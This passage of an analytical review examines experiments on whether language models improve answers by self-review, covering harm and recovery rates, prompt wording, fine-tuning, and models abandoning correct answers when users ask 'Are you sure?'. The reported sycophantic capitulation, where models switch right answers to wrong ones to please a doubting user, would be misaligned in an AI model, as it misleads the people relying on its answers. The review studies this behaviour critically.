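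At those higher temperatures, GPT-4 lost between 4 and 8 points under "find problems". The full-set loss of 10.6 points at temperature 0 is much closer to these results than to the first version's finding of no change, and it weakens the earlier evidence that temperature 0 protected GPT-4 from the biased prompt.

The later version's appendix still gives the old GPT-4 counts, which contradict its main table. The two versions name different GPT-3.5 snapshots but report the same CommonsenseQA results for that model, to two decimal places, under all three prompts. Two snapshots would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so the numbers probably come from a single run, and it is unclear which snapshot produced them.

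The full-set result bears on whether stronger models spoil fewer correct answers. GPT-4 must have spoiled at least 129 of its 1,027 correct answers, a harm rate of at least 12.6%. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-3.5 and 3.8% for Mistral, which had far lower initial accuracy. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had seemed far steadier than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark.

### Six benchmarks and the word "universally"

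The later version covers four more benchmarks. One is HotpotQA, this time with the supporting documents that Huang and colleagues had withheld. The others are two subjects (formal logic and conceptual physics) from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; a BIG-Bench task on whether statements about sport are plausible; and SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the net change in correct answers, calculated from the reported percentages, first under the "find problems" prompt and then under the neutral prompt.

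| Benchmark (questions) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (1,221) | −117 / +1 | −129 / +6 | +10 / +8 | −153 / +1 |
| HotpotQA (100) | −9 / +16 | −8 / +1 | 0 / +3 | 0 / +5 |
| MMLU, two subjects (361) | −5 / +5 | −17 / +4 | +16 / +3 | −20 / +2 |
| BIG-Bench sports (197) | −64 / +11 | −67 / 0 | 0 / +2 | −50 / +1 |
| GSM8K (1,319; GPT-4: 200) | +8 / +4 | −10 / +1 | +4 / +15 | not reported |
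| SVAMP (300) | −15 / +1 | −13 / +2 | −1 / +1 | −32 / +12 |

No model lost accuracy under the neutral prompt on any of the six benchmarks, whereas accuracy fell in 16 of 23 tests under the "find problems" prompt. This shows that much of the earlier decline depended on wording. The clearest case is the sports task, which has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The find-problems prompt reduced GPT-3.5 from 83% to 51% and GPT-4 from 91% to 57%. Under the balanced prompt, they also lost 30 and 24 correct answers on this task, which supports the suspicion that mentioning a possible error is enough to make a model change correct answers.

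But "universally improves" is too strong. GPT-4 made no gain on the sports task, and seven of the 22 gains were of a single question, so significance tests on individual results would have little statistical power. Across all the benchmarks each model was tested on, the neutral prompt raised accuracy by between 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-3.5, 27 of the 38 additional correct answers came from HotpotQA and the sports task, which together made up less than a tenth of its questions.

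Mistral, the weakest of the four, lost accuracy only once under "find problems", by one question, while GPT-4 lost accuracy on all six benchmarks. We would expect the opposite if weaker models were more likely to spoil their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may explain why only the GPT models lost accuracy on HotpotQA. OpenAI trained these models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer, and this might make them more responsive to a hint that something is wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1 lost more than either GPT model on CommonsenseQA. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which models and benchmarks a biased prompt will affect.

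### Verdicts before reasons

Liu and colleagues also wanted to know why temperature affected some models more than others. To isolate the review, they used the neutral prompt, kept the temperature at 0 for the initial answers, and varied it only in the two later steps. The table shows the net change on CommonsenseQA in percentage points.

| Temperature of the review | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (200 questions) |
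|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | +3.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | +3.0 |
| 1.0 | −2.4 | +3.5 |
| 1.2 | −3.0 | +4.5 |
| 1.5 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

GPT-3.5 did steadily worse as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 kept its gain until the highest setting. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which the models write their reviews. GPT-3.5 tends to give its verdict first and then justify it, whereas GPT-4 tends to discuss the question before giving its verdict.

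The order matters because a model chooses each word based on a set of probabilities. Suppose GPT-3.5 must begin with "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 80% at temperature 1. It will then write "no" in 20% of its reviews. At temperature 1.5 the probabilities move closer together and the share of "no" rises to about 28%, while at temperature 0 the model always writes "yes". After the model writes "no", the reasons that follow tend to support it, and the revised answer changes too.

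When a model has already written out its reasons, giving a verdict is close to copying a conclusion already in the text, so the probability of that verdict might be 99%. The model would then write the opposite verdict in 1% of reviews at temperature 1 and in about 4% at temperature 1.5. A temperature of zero removes the randomness whether the verdict comes before or after the reasons, but it helps only if the likelier verdict is also the better one. Liu and colleagues assume that it usually is, because they take the likeliest verdict to reflect what the model knows.

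Their explanation leaves out the randomness in the reasons. At a high temperature, a model that reasons first may produce a bad argument and then adopt its conclusion. The evidence about order is also weak. In the paper's example, a question about revolving doors, GPT-3.5 opens with "Yes" and GPT-4 ends by naming the answer, "bank". But GPT-4's first sentence already calls the initial response logical and well reasoned, which amounts to a verdict. The two models also differ in many other ways. A direct test would instruct GPT-3.5 to give its reasons first and see whether it then withstood higher temperatures.

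Mistral's results do not support a general rule that zero is the best temperature. With the neutral prompt at temperature 0, it had 806 correct answers before the review and 814 after. At each of the six higher temperatures, it had at least 831 before and at least 833 after, and the review changed the number of correct answers by between −2 and +4.

### Neutral prompts in other experiments

Huang and colleagues had tried a similar prompt on the same GPT-4 snapshot, also at temperature 0, telling the model to verify whether its answer was correct and to explain. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K. With the same prompt, Llama-2-70B fell from 64% to 24% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The word "correct" is unlikely to explain this drop by itself, because Liu and colleagues' balanced prompt also contains it, and their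 largest loss with that prompt on CommonsenseQA was 3.4 points, for GPT-3.5. A prompt that looks neutral to a person can evidently have very different effects on different models.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues from the same month as the first version, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found no major work in which models successfully corrected themselves in general tasks under fair conditions, using only feedback from their own prompting.

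In 2026 Zhang tested how the wording of a review prompt affects 11 open-weight models, holding the initial answers fixed so that only the review could differ. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. One prompt was neutral, two encouraged the models to keep their answers, and two encouraged them to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, though least under the neutral one, and the more forceful instructions to switch added more errors than corrections. These results support Liu and colleagues' view that wording matters, but contradict the claim that a neutral prompt is enough to improve accuracy. Zhang's test was stricter in one respect, because the neutral prompt told models not to change an answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it.

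Newer models improve after self-review more often, but not always. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0. Scores rose after self-review in 31 of 35 combinations of model and task. The four declines came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large, which each lost accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and did worse in a word game. In Codenames, a game where a player gives one-word clues to a teammate, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its initial clue in about 99% of turns.

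## Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, measured separately in eleven models

The harm and recovery rates for GPT-4 in the earlier experiments come from small samples, with at most 38 initial errors. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), of Peking University and Alibaba, measured both rates directly in eleven models on six benchmarks. They reported these as the Confidence Level (one minus the harm rate) and the Critique Score (the recovery rate).

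The review prompt asked the question again without mentioning errors or telling the model to check anything. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2025) offers repeating the question as one of two remedies for models that waver between answers.

### How repeated sampling gives the two rates

At a temperature above zero, a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore put each question to the open-weight models ten times and had them review each answer. Suppose a model gets a question right six times and keeps five of those answers after review, and gets it wrong four times and corrects one. For that question, review harmed one of six right answers and fixed one of four wrong ones. The benchmark's harm rate is the share of right answers made wrong across all questions, and its recovery rate is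 the share of wrong answers corrected.

To save on API calls, the researchers sampled the GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen-Max only three times per question, on at most 500 questions per benchmark. On GSM8K, this gave about 96 wrong initial answers from GPT-4, compared with 9 and 11 in the earlier experiments. These wrong answers are not all independent, because a model can get the same hard question wrong all three times.

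For open-weight models on multiple-choice tests, the researchers read the probability the model gave to each option instead of sampling answers. They then presented each option in turn as the model's initial answer, asked the question again and read the new probabilities. These models therefore chose an option without writing out any reasoning. The GPT models' probabilities were not available, so their rates on the same tests come from sampled answers.

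### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral on six benchmarks

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots date from January and April 2024, and Mistral 7B is the third version, so all three are newer than the versions in the earlier experiments. GSM8K, IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) require written answers, while MMLU, BoolQ and CommonsenseQA offer a fixed set of options. The table gives accuracy before and after the review, and the harm and recovery rates, all in percent.

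| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Harm / recovery | GPT-4 accuracy | Harm / recovery | Mistral accuracy | Harm / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 → 84.0 | 4.4 / 33.8 | 93.6 → 92.1 | 3.2 / 23.9 | 50.1 → 51.1 | 9.1 / 11.0 |
| IFEval | 65.9 → 67.7 | 5.8 / 16.6 | 79.1 → 81.9 | 3.3 / 26.2 | 44.2 → 43.6 | 9.3 / 6.3 |
| HumanEval | 64.4 → 66.3 | 8.5 / 20.6 | 82.5 → 83.9 | 4.2 / 27.9 | 32.4 → 32.1 | 15.2 / 6.8 |
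| MMLU | 65.3 → 65.6 | 10.4 / 20.5 | 84.3 → 82.3 | 11.6 / 49.6 | 59.2 → 59.2 | 1.6 / 2.3 |
| BoolQ | 68.5 → 70.3 | 24.3 / 58.8 | 80.5 → 78.6 | 12.2 / 40.6 | 61.4 → 62.5 | 1.5 / 5.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.9 → 76.2 | 13.3 / 34.4 | 85.0 → 77.4 | 18.3 / 52.9 | 70.0 → 71.2 | 1.0 / 6.5 |

On all three written benchmarks, GPT-4 had the lowest harm rate and Mistral the highest. This supports the hypothesis that stronger models spoil fewer answers, and does so more clearly than either earlier experiment. The other models fit the pattern on GSM8K, where the four models that started below 82% accuracy spoiled 4.1% to 9.1% of their right answers and the six that started above it spoiled 0.1% to 3.2%. These figures leave out GLM4-9B, whose reported GSM8K accuracies are probably a copying error, since they are identical to its HumanEval ones and contradict another table in the paper.

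The order changes on the multiple-choice tests, where Mistral had by far the lowest harm rate. On MMLU it changed only 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected only 2.3% of its wrong answers. In total, fewer than 2% of its answers switched between right and wrong, compared with almost 18% of GPT-4's. Mistral's low harm rate is no sign of skill, because it kept nearly all its answers.

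Choosing an option without writing out its reasoning may have made Mistral change its answers less often, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mistral also changed very few answers on CommonsenseQA under Liu and colleagues' neutral prompt, where it did write out its reviews.

GPT-4 corrected half of its errors on MMLU, but its accuracy still fell by two points. Out of every 100 questions, it corrected about 8 wrong answers and spoiled about 10 right ones. With its initial accuracy and harm rate (the share of right answers it spoiled), it would have had to correct 62% of its errors to break even. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% initial accuracy, even correcting every error could not make up for a harm rate above 5.3%.

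The most surprising result is that GPT-4 kept only 81.7% of its right answers on CommonsenseQA. Its initial accuracy was 85%, and the questions it got right were probably easier than average, so it should have kept at least 85% of those answers if it had ignored them and answered afresh. Seeing a correct answer followed by the same question therefore made GPT-4 less likely to answer correctly. It may have treated the repetition as a sign that the answer was wrong, in which case even this prompt was not neutral.

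### What size changes within a model family

Models of different sizes from one family share much of their design and training data, so comparing them removes many of the differences other than size that exist between, say, Mistral and GPT-4. Yang and colleagues tested three such pairs: Meta's Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, and DeepSeek's model with 7 and 67 billion. The larger model had higher initial accuracy in all 18 comparisons. The table gives the harm and recovery rates in percent, with the smaller model first.

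| Benchmark | Llama-3 harm | Recovery | Qwen2.5 harm | Recovery | DeepSeek harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.3 → 2.7 | 44.9 → 48.1 | 0.6 → 0.1 | 14.5 → 7.5 | 4.1 → 0.9 | 5.6 → 3.7 |
| IFEval | 7.2 → 3.6 | 29.7 → 30.1 | 3.9 → 2.9 | 20.8 → 17.3 | 7.0 → 3.3 | 6.1 → 5.3 |
| HumanEval | 22.3 → 15.2 | 19.4 → 25.8 | 3.5 → 2.5 | 14.0 → 8.9 | 0.3 → 2.8 | 0.6 → 4.7 |
| MMLU | 5.1 → 2.8 | 13.1 → 16.2 | 6.7 → 1.8 | 18.0 → 13.5 | 1.3 → 5.2 | 1.3 → 12.9 |
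| BoolQ | 14.0 → 15.3 | 29.8 → 49.3 | 6.1 → 6.1 | 13.8 → 41.5 | 1.2 → 10.1 | 1.2 → 23.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.1 → 2.9 | 23.0 → 22.3 | 6.4 → 1.6 | 26.9 → 18.0 | 0.3 → 4.6 | 1.3 → 20.5 |

The larger model had the lower harm rate in 12 of the 18 comparisons and tied in one. Four of the five exceptions come from DeepSeek, whose smaller model changed so few answers on those benchmarks that it could hardly make any correct ones wrong. Size had no consistent effect on recovery, which was higher in the larger model in ten comparisons and lower in eight. Recovery mostly rose with size in Llama-3 and mostly fell in Qwen2.5. A larger model makes fewer errors, and those that remain are probably harder, which could lower its recovery rate even if its reviews are better.

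A lower harm rate may also reflect steadier answers rather than better reviews. In *Nudgeability* (2026), nobody asked the models for a review. They answered questions once without tools and once with a tool available, and the paper counted only cases where they didn't use the tool. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the share of right answers that became wrong was 10.0% for the smallest model and 5.6% for the largest. Among three sizes of Gemma 4, it fell from 21.0% to 3.0%. The share of wrong answers that became right showed no trend with size. Changing the prompt alone thus produced much the same pattern as asking for a review.

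Yang and colleagues conclude that models from the same family tend to behave alike, and suggest that shared pre-training data is the reason. The averages over the six benchmarks support the similarity but don't test the explanation. Recovery rates were 26.7% and 32.0% for the two Llama-3 models, 18.0% and 17.8% for Qwen2.5, and 2.7% and 11.8% for DeepSeek. The highest and lowest families differed by more than 20 points at either size, while moving to the larger model in a family changed the average by 9 points at most. Average harm rates also differed more between families than between sizes.

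The DeepSeek pair does not fit the family pattern well, though. On MMLU, the 67-billion-parameter model's harm and recovery rates, 5.2% and 12.9%, are very different from those of the smaller DeepSeek model but almost the same as those of Llama-3 8B, 5.1% and 13.1%. DeepSeek 67B and Llama-3 8B also had similar initial accuracy, 65.3% and 62.2%, so capability may explain this case better than family does. The experiment also cannot identify pre-training data as the cause of similarities within a family, because all the models were chat versions, and models in one family usually share the later training that teaches them to respond to users.

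### The Relative Self-correction Score

Models are hard to rank by two separate rates, since one model may keep more right answers while another fixes more wrong ones. Yang and colleagues therefore combine the rates in a Relative Self-correction Score, which is meant to remove the influence of initial accuracy. The score places a model's accuracy after review on a scale between the lowest and highest plausible values.

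To find those values, they assume that a model is at least as likely to be right after a correct initial answer as it is on an average question, and at most as likely after a wrong one. With initial accuracy a, this means that the share of right answers kept is at least a and the recovery rate is at most a. In the worst case, the model keeps a share a of its right answers and repairs nothing, so its accuracy after review is a × a = a². In the best case, it keeps every right answer and repairs a share a of the wrong ones, which gives a + (1 − a)a = 2a − a². If b is the actual accuracy after review, the score is:

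score = (b − a²) / (2a − 2a²)

GPT-3.5 began at 81.3% accuracy on GSM8K, so its bounds are 66.1% and 96.5%. Its revised accuracy of 84.0% is 59% of the way from the lower bound to the upper, which gives a score of 0.59. GPT-4 began at 93.6%, so its bounds are 87.6% and 99.6%. Its revised accuracy of 92.1% gives a score of about 0.38.

The formula can also be written in terms of the net change:

score = 0.5 + net change / (2a(1 − a))

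A model therefore scores 0.5 if its accuracy doesn't change, more if it rises and less if it falls. The score adjusts for how much accuracy can plausibly change. GPT-4 lost 1.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, but its score was lower on GSM8K (0.38 compared with 0.43) because accuracy has less room to change at 93.6% than at 84.3%.

The score does not correct for the base-rate effect. In the earlier example, where the models share a harm rate of 3% and a recovery rate of 30%, the model that starts at 50% accuracy scores 0.77 and the one that starts at 95% scores 0.36.

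This effect accounts for most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K. At their measured rates, revision would leave accuracy unchanged at almost the same initial accuracy for both models, 88.5% for GPT-3.5 and 88.2% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 started below that point and gained, while GPT-4 started above it and lost. GPT-4 would have gained 1.9 points and scored 0.56 if it had kept its own rates but started at GPT-3.5's initial accuracy, close to GPT-3.5's 0.59. GPT-3.5 would have lost 2.0 points and scored 0.34 if it had started at GPT-4's initial accuracy, below GPT-4's 0.38. The rates would probably change too, because the two models fail on different questions. But GPT-3.5's higher score does not show that it was the better reviewer.

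The score also doesn't show how many answers changed. DeepSeek 7B on MMLU and Llama-3 70B on BoolQ both scored 0.50, but DeepSeek spoiled 1.3% of its right answers and repaired 1.3% of its wrong ones, while Llama-3 spoiled 15.3% and repaired 49.3%. The bounds are not strict limits either. Yang and colleagues report that their results support the assumption behind the bounds, but GPT-4 violated it on CommonsenseQA, where it started at 85.0% accuracy and kept only 81.7% of its right answers.

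Repeated reviews should move accuracy towards the break-even point only if the two rates stay constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that Llama-3 8B's rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds. When they supplied sets of initial answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, the model ended at about the same accuracy each time. It saw only its latest answer in each round, so a model that sees all its earlier answers might behave differently.

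### Prompts that push towards confidence or criticism

Yang and colleagues also tried to raise both rates at once by changing the review prompt. Using Llama-3 8B, they compared plain repetition with a confidence prompt and a critique prompt. In the confidence prompt, they told the model "I think your answer is likely to be correct" and asked it to refine the answer. In the critique prompt, they asked "Are you sure?" and told the model to reconsider. The net changes below, in percentage points, are calculated from the two rates and the model's initial accuracy.

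| Benchmark | Prompt | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Confidence | 6.5% | 32.9% | +4.9 |
| | Repeat the question | 8.3% | 44.9% | +7.1 |
| | Critique | 22.3% | 47.9% | −1.9 |
| MMLU | Confidence | 1.0% | 2.0% | +0.1 |
| | Repeat the question | 5.1% | 13.1% | +1.8 |
| | Critique | 28.9% | 36.0% | −4.4 |
| BoolQ | Confidence | 3.9% | 8.9% | +0.9 |
| | Repeat the question | 14.0% | 29.8% | +2.5 |
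| | Critique | 45.4% | 62.3% | −4.8 |

(The paper prints the recovery rate for the critique prompt on MMLU as 26.0%, but the difference and the average it reports both imply 36.0%.)

As the prompt became more critical, the recovery rate (wrong answers fixed) and the harm rate (right answers spoiled) both rose on all three benchmarks, but the trade-off worsened. On GSM8K, moving from the confidence prompt to plain repetition raised the recovery rate by 12 points and the harm rate by less than 2. Moving on to the critique prompt added only 3 points of recovery and 14 points of harm. Plain repetition therefore gave the best accuracy on every benchmark.

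Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues showed the model four examples, some in which a right answer stayed the same and some in which a wrong answer became right. Both the harm rate and the recovery rate fell when more of the examples showed unchanged right answers, and rose when more showed corrected wrong answers. With two of each, the model behaved much as it did without examples.

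A system can also have the model judge each answer several times and revise it only if enough judgements are negative. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared revising when any, most or all of the judgements were negative. Requiring more negative judgements protects more right answers but catches fewer wrong ones. None of the rules removed this trade-off, and over repeated reviews the models spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones.

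### Fine-tuning that improved both rates

Yang and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. They started from the base version of Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model, and compared four kinds of training data. Standard fine-tuning gives the model a question and teaches it the right answer. "Keep" training also shows it a right initial answer and teaches it to give a right answer again. "Fix" training shows it a wrong initial answer and teaches it the right one. The fourth method mixes the last two. (The paper calls them CLT, CST and CCT.)

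| Benchmark | Training | Accuracy before → after | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Standard | 39.3 → 40.3 | 24.8% | 17.7% |
| | Keep | 30.3 → 34.2 | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| | Fix | 33.1 → 42.2 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| | Mixed | 36.0 → 44.2 | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| MMLU | Standard | 48.6 → 48.9 | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| | Keep | 26.4 → 26.4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Fix | 47.6 → 27.4 | 94.9% | 47.6% |
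| | Mixed | 51.2 → 55.5 | 14.5% | 24.0% |
| BoolQ | Standard | 63.6 → 63.8 | 24.2% | 42.8% |
| | Keep | 53.8 → 53.8 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| | Fix | 58.8 → 41.5 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| | Mixed | 62.4 → 74.0 | 16.3% | 57.8% |

After "keep" training on MMLU, a model barely better than guessing had a harm rate of 0.1%. The training data had always rewarded repeating the answer shown, so the model apparently learned to copy it, which didn't require judging whether it was correct. In the "fix" training data for BoolQ, every initial answer was wrong. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, so the model could succeed by always switching, again without judging correctness. After this training, it corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers and changed 98.7% of its right answers to wrong ones.

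With the mixed data, always copying or always switching no longer works, so the model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K and BoolQ, mixed training lowered the harm rate and raised the recovery rate compared with standard fine-tuning, though recovery on GSM8K rose by less than a point. On MMLU, it halved the harm rate, but the recovery rate fell from 28.6% to 24.0%. Accuracy after review was highest with the mixed data on all three benchmarks.

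On BoolQ, accuracy after review peaked when about 40% of the training examples were "keep" examples. Mixed training gave slightly lower initial accuracy than standard fine-tuning on GSM8K and BoolQ, but combining the two methods gave high accuracy both before and after review. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with more elaborate ones, such as reinforcement learning. All four versions began as the same model with the same number of parameters, yet their harm rates on BoolQ ranged from 0.9% to 98.7%.

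## How often models change their minds when told to think again

Commercial models with similar initial accuracy can differ in how many answers they keep almost as much as Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned versions do. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024; published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025), Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral Large 2 to think again about answers they had just given. Pawitan and Holmes used each model's persistence, the share of answers it kept, as a measure of its confidence.

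### Similar accuracy, different persistence

The models answered 187 causal judgement questions, on whether one event in a short story caused another, and 250 formal fallacy questions, on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Each of these questions has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The models also answered 46 puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics. Pawitan and Holmes tried three wordings of the request to think again, including a simple one and one that came after the model had rated its confidence in its answer.

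On the first two sets, the models' initial accuracy was between 62% and 70%. Their second answers were often less accurate than their first. They kept right answers more often than wrong ones, but often not by enough to offset the base-rate effect.

The models differed far more in how often they kept their answers than in how accurate they were. On formal fallacies, GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o changed 18%. The three main models' initial scores were within eight points of each other, so ability on the task cannot explain differences this large.

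The wording of the request mattered just as much. On causal judgement, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers after the simple request and 98% after the request that followed the confidence question. The task has only two options, so changing a right answer makes it wrong and changing a wrong one makes it right. These figures therefore limit how much accuracy can have changed. If Mistral Large 2 started at 62%, the bottom of the range, and all the answers it kept were right, it would have ended with those 13% plus the 38% that were initially wrong, or 51%. From any higher starting point it would have ended lower. The simple request therefore lowered its accuracy by at least 11 points and made at least 79% of its right answers wrong, while the other request changed its accuracy by at most about 2 points.

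The confidence question may have had its effect by adding text to the conversation. Pawitan and Holmes found that the models strongly overstated their confidence. A model that has just rated its answer highly has that rating in its context when it is asked to reconsider.

Pawitan and Holmes also compared how often the models kept their answers with the probabilities the models assigned to their words. These probabilities only partly explained why the models kept their answers. Huang and colleagues had left open whether models that change their answers less often are more confident or less influenced by the prompt, and both seem to play a role. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no coherent internal sense of confidence.

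### Newer versions and the guess about size

Newer versions did not always change their answers less often. GPT-4o changed far fewer answers than GPT-4, but Mistral Large 2 changed more than its predecessor, Mistral Large. Pawitan and Holmes give no figures for Mistral Large. They suggest that the number of parameters may explain the differences between models.

The paper's own results cannot test whether model size is the main cause, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of any of its models in the comparison. Mistral AI gives 123 billion parameters for Mistral Large 2 but has published no count for Mistral Large. The effect of wording counts against size as the main cause, since the same model, Mistral Large 2, kept 13% of its answers under one wording and 98% under another.

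### A user who asks "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?*, a Salesforce study by Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), tested ten models on seven classification tasks, including science questions, legal contracts, logical fallacies and New Yorker cartoon captions. After each answer, a simulated user challenged the model with one of five scripted lines. If the model's reply was unclear, the user asked for its final answer. The researchers ran 67,640 conversations at temperature 0 and called the change in accuracy the FlipFlop effect.

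On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The table lists the models by initial accuracy. All figures are percentages except the net change, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.6 | 65.5 | 77.7 | −13.7 |
| Command-XL | 59.0 | 11.8 | 18.1 | −1.3 |
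| Llama-2 13B | 59.1 | 58.8 | 63.5 | −16.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 | 47.2 | 58.7 | −14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.9 | 54.9 | 79.7 | −19.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 71.4 | −35.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 74.3 | 40.9 | 52.1 | −21.6 |
| Claude 2 | 75.1 | 53.4 | 69.7 | −24.8 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 79.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 10.4 | 30.3 | −6.4 |

(Initial accuracy is an average over all seven tasks. The other columns leave out tasks on which a model scored less than five points above guessing.)

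The harm rate is the share of right answers that a model changes. It tends to be lower for more accurate models, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 across the ten models, but this correlation depends heavily on GPT-4 and PaLM 2 at one end and Llama-2 7B at the other. The five models with initial accuracy between 60% and 76% show no clear trend.

In these averages, a model's net change in accuracy has almost no relation to its capability. Ranking the ten models by initial accuracy and by change in accuracy gives a correlation close to zero. Laban and colleagues report a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the two measures, presumably across individual combinations of model and task. Llama-2 7B changed a larger share of its right answers than Claude 1.3 did but lost less than half as much accuracy. The base-rate effect probably explains much of this.

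Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but changing a wrong answer does not always correct it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured corrections directly. Under similar pressure, a Qwen model abandoned 42% of its right answers and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones, while a Llama model abandoned 43% and corrected 14%.

Two of the five challenges were nearly identical, but "Are you sure?" lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. The four extra words contain no information about the question, yet they raised the harm rate from 25% to 54%. The effect was also large when the user cited a teacher or claimed a doctorate in linguistics.

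Laban and colleagues suspected that models learn to give way because their training data rarely includes challenges to correct answers. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 10,000 artificial conversations. In half of them, the right response was to keep the original answer. When the conversations covered a single task, apologies almost disappeared, but the loss of accuracy grew from 9.5 points to between 17 and 19. With three tasks and some ordinary instruction data, the loss shrank to 3.8 points, though it was still 12.9 on the hardest tasks and challenges.

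### Yielding and self-review

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is another possible explanation for answer changes that look like failed self-correction. The model may have gone along with the user without evaluating its answer, rather than reviewing the answer and making a mistake.

The rival explanation could apply to some self-review experiments, because a biased prompt such as "find problems with your answer" also implies an error. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 abandoned 55% of its right answers, within the 50–68% estimated for its CommonsenseQA run with the "find problems" prompt. The tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But GPT-3.5 also apologized in 78% of its conversations with the doubtful user, much as it had apologized for a correct answer to the sheep problem before checking it.

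A model can reasonably give some weight to a user's doubt, because people presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and users object to 20% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They will challenge 16 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the challenged answers are right, so the model should check them but usually keep them. At this accuracy, most challenged answers would be wrong only if users objected to wrong answers more than four times as often as to right ones. In the FlipFlop experiment, the simulated user challenged every answer, so a challenge was no evidence of an error, but the models had no information showing this.

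Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, separated the effect of reconsidering an answer from the effect of disagreement. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then showed it made-up advice, presented as another model's, and let it answer again. The advice agreed with the initial answer, opposed it or was blanked out. They also varied whether Gemma could see its initial answer.

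When Gemma could see its answer, it never changed its mind if the advice was blank, but it did so 39% of the time if the advice opposed its answer. Disagreement therefore caused all of these changes, though Gemma had no room to write out its reasoning and so had little chance to find an error by itself. With its answer hidden, it changed its mind about 12% of the time under blank advice and 85% under opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues calculated that, with the answer hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, given the adviser's stated accuracy.

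Whether a model corrects a claim also depends on who appears to have made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept a wrong claim the same and changed only its source label. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labeled as coming from an outside source, such as the user, than when it was labeled as the model's own thoughts. The difference was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. A model may therefore miss an error in its own answer that it would point out in someone else's.

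### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still differ in these ways. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer they asked "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, told the model "You are wrong!" The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Initially right | After "Are you sure?" | Harm / recovery | After "You are wrong!" | Harm / recovery |
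|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 1% / 23% | 166 | 8% / 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 54% / 9% | 114 | 23% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 7% / 14% | 49 | 71% / 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 8% / 9% | 77 | 19% / 14% |

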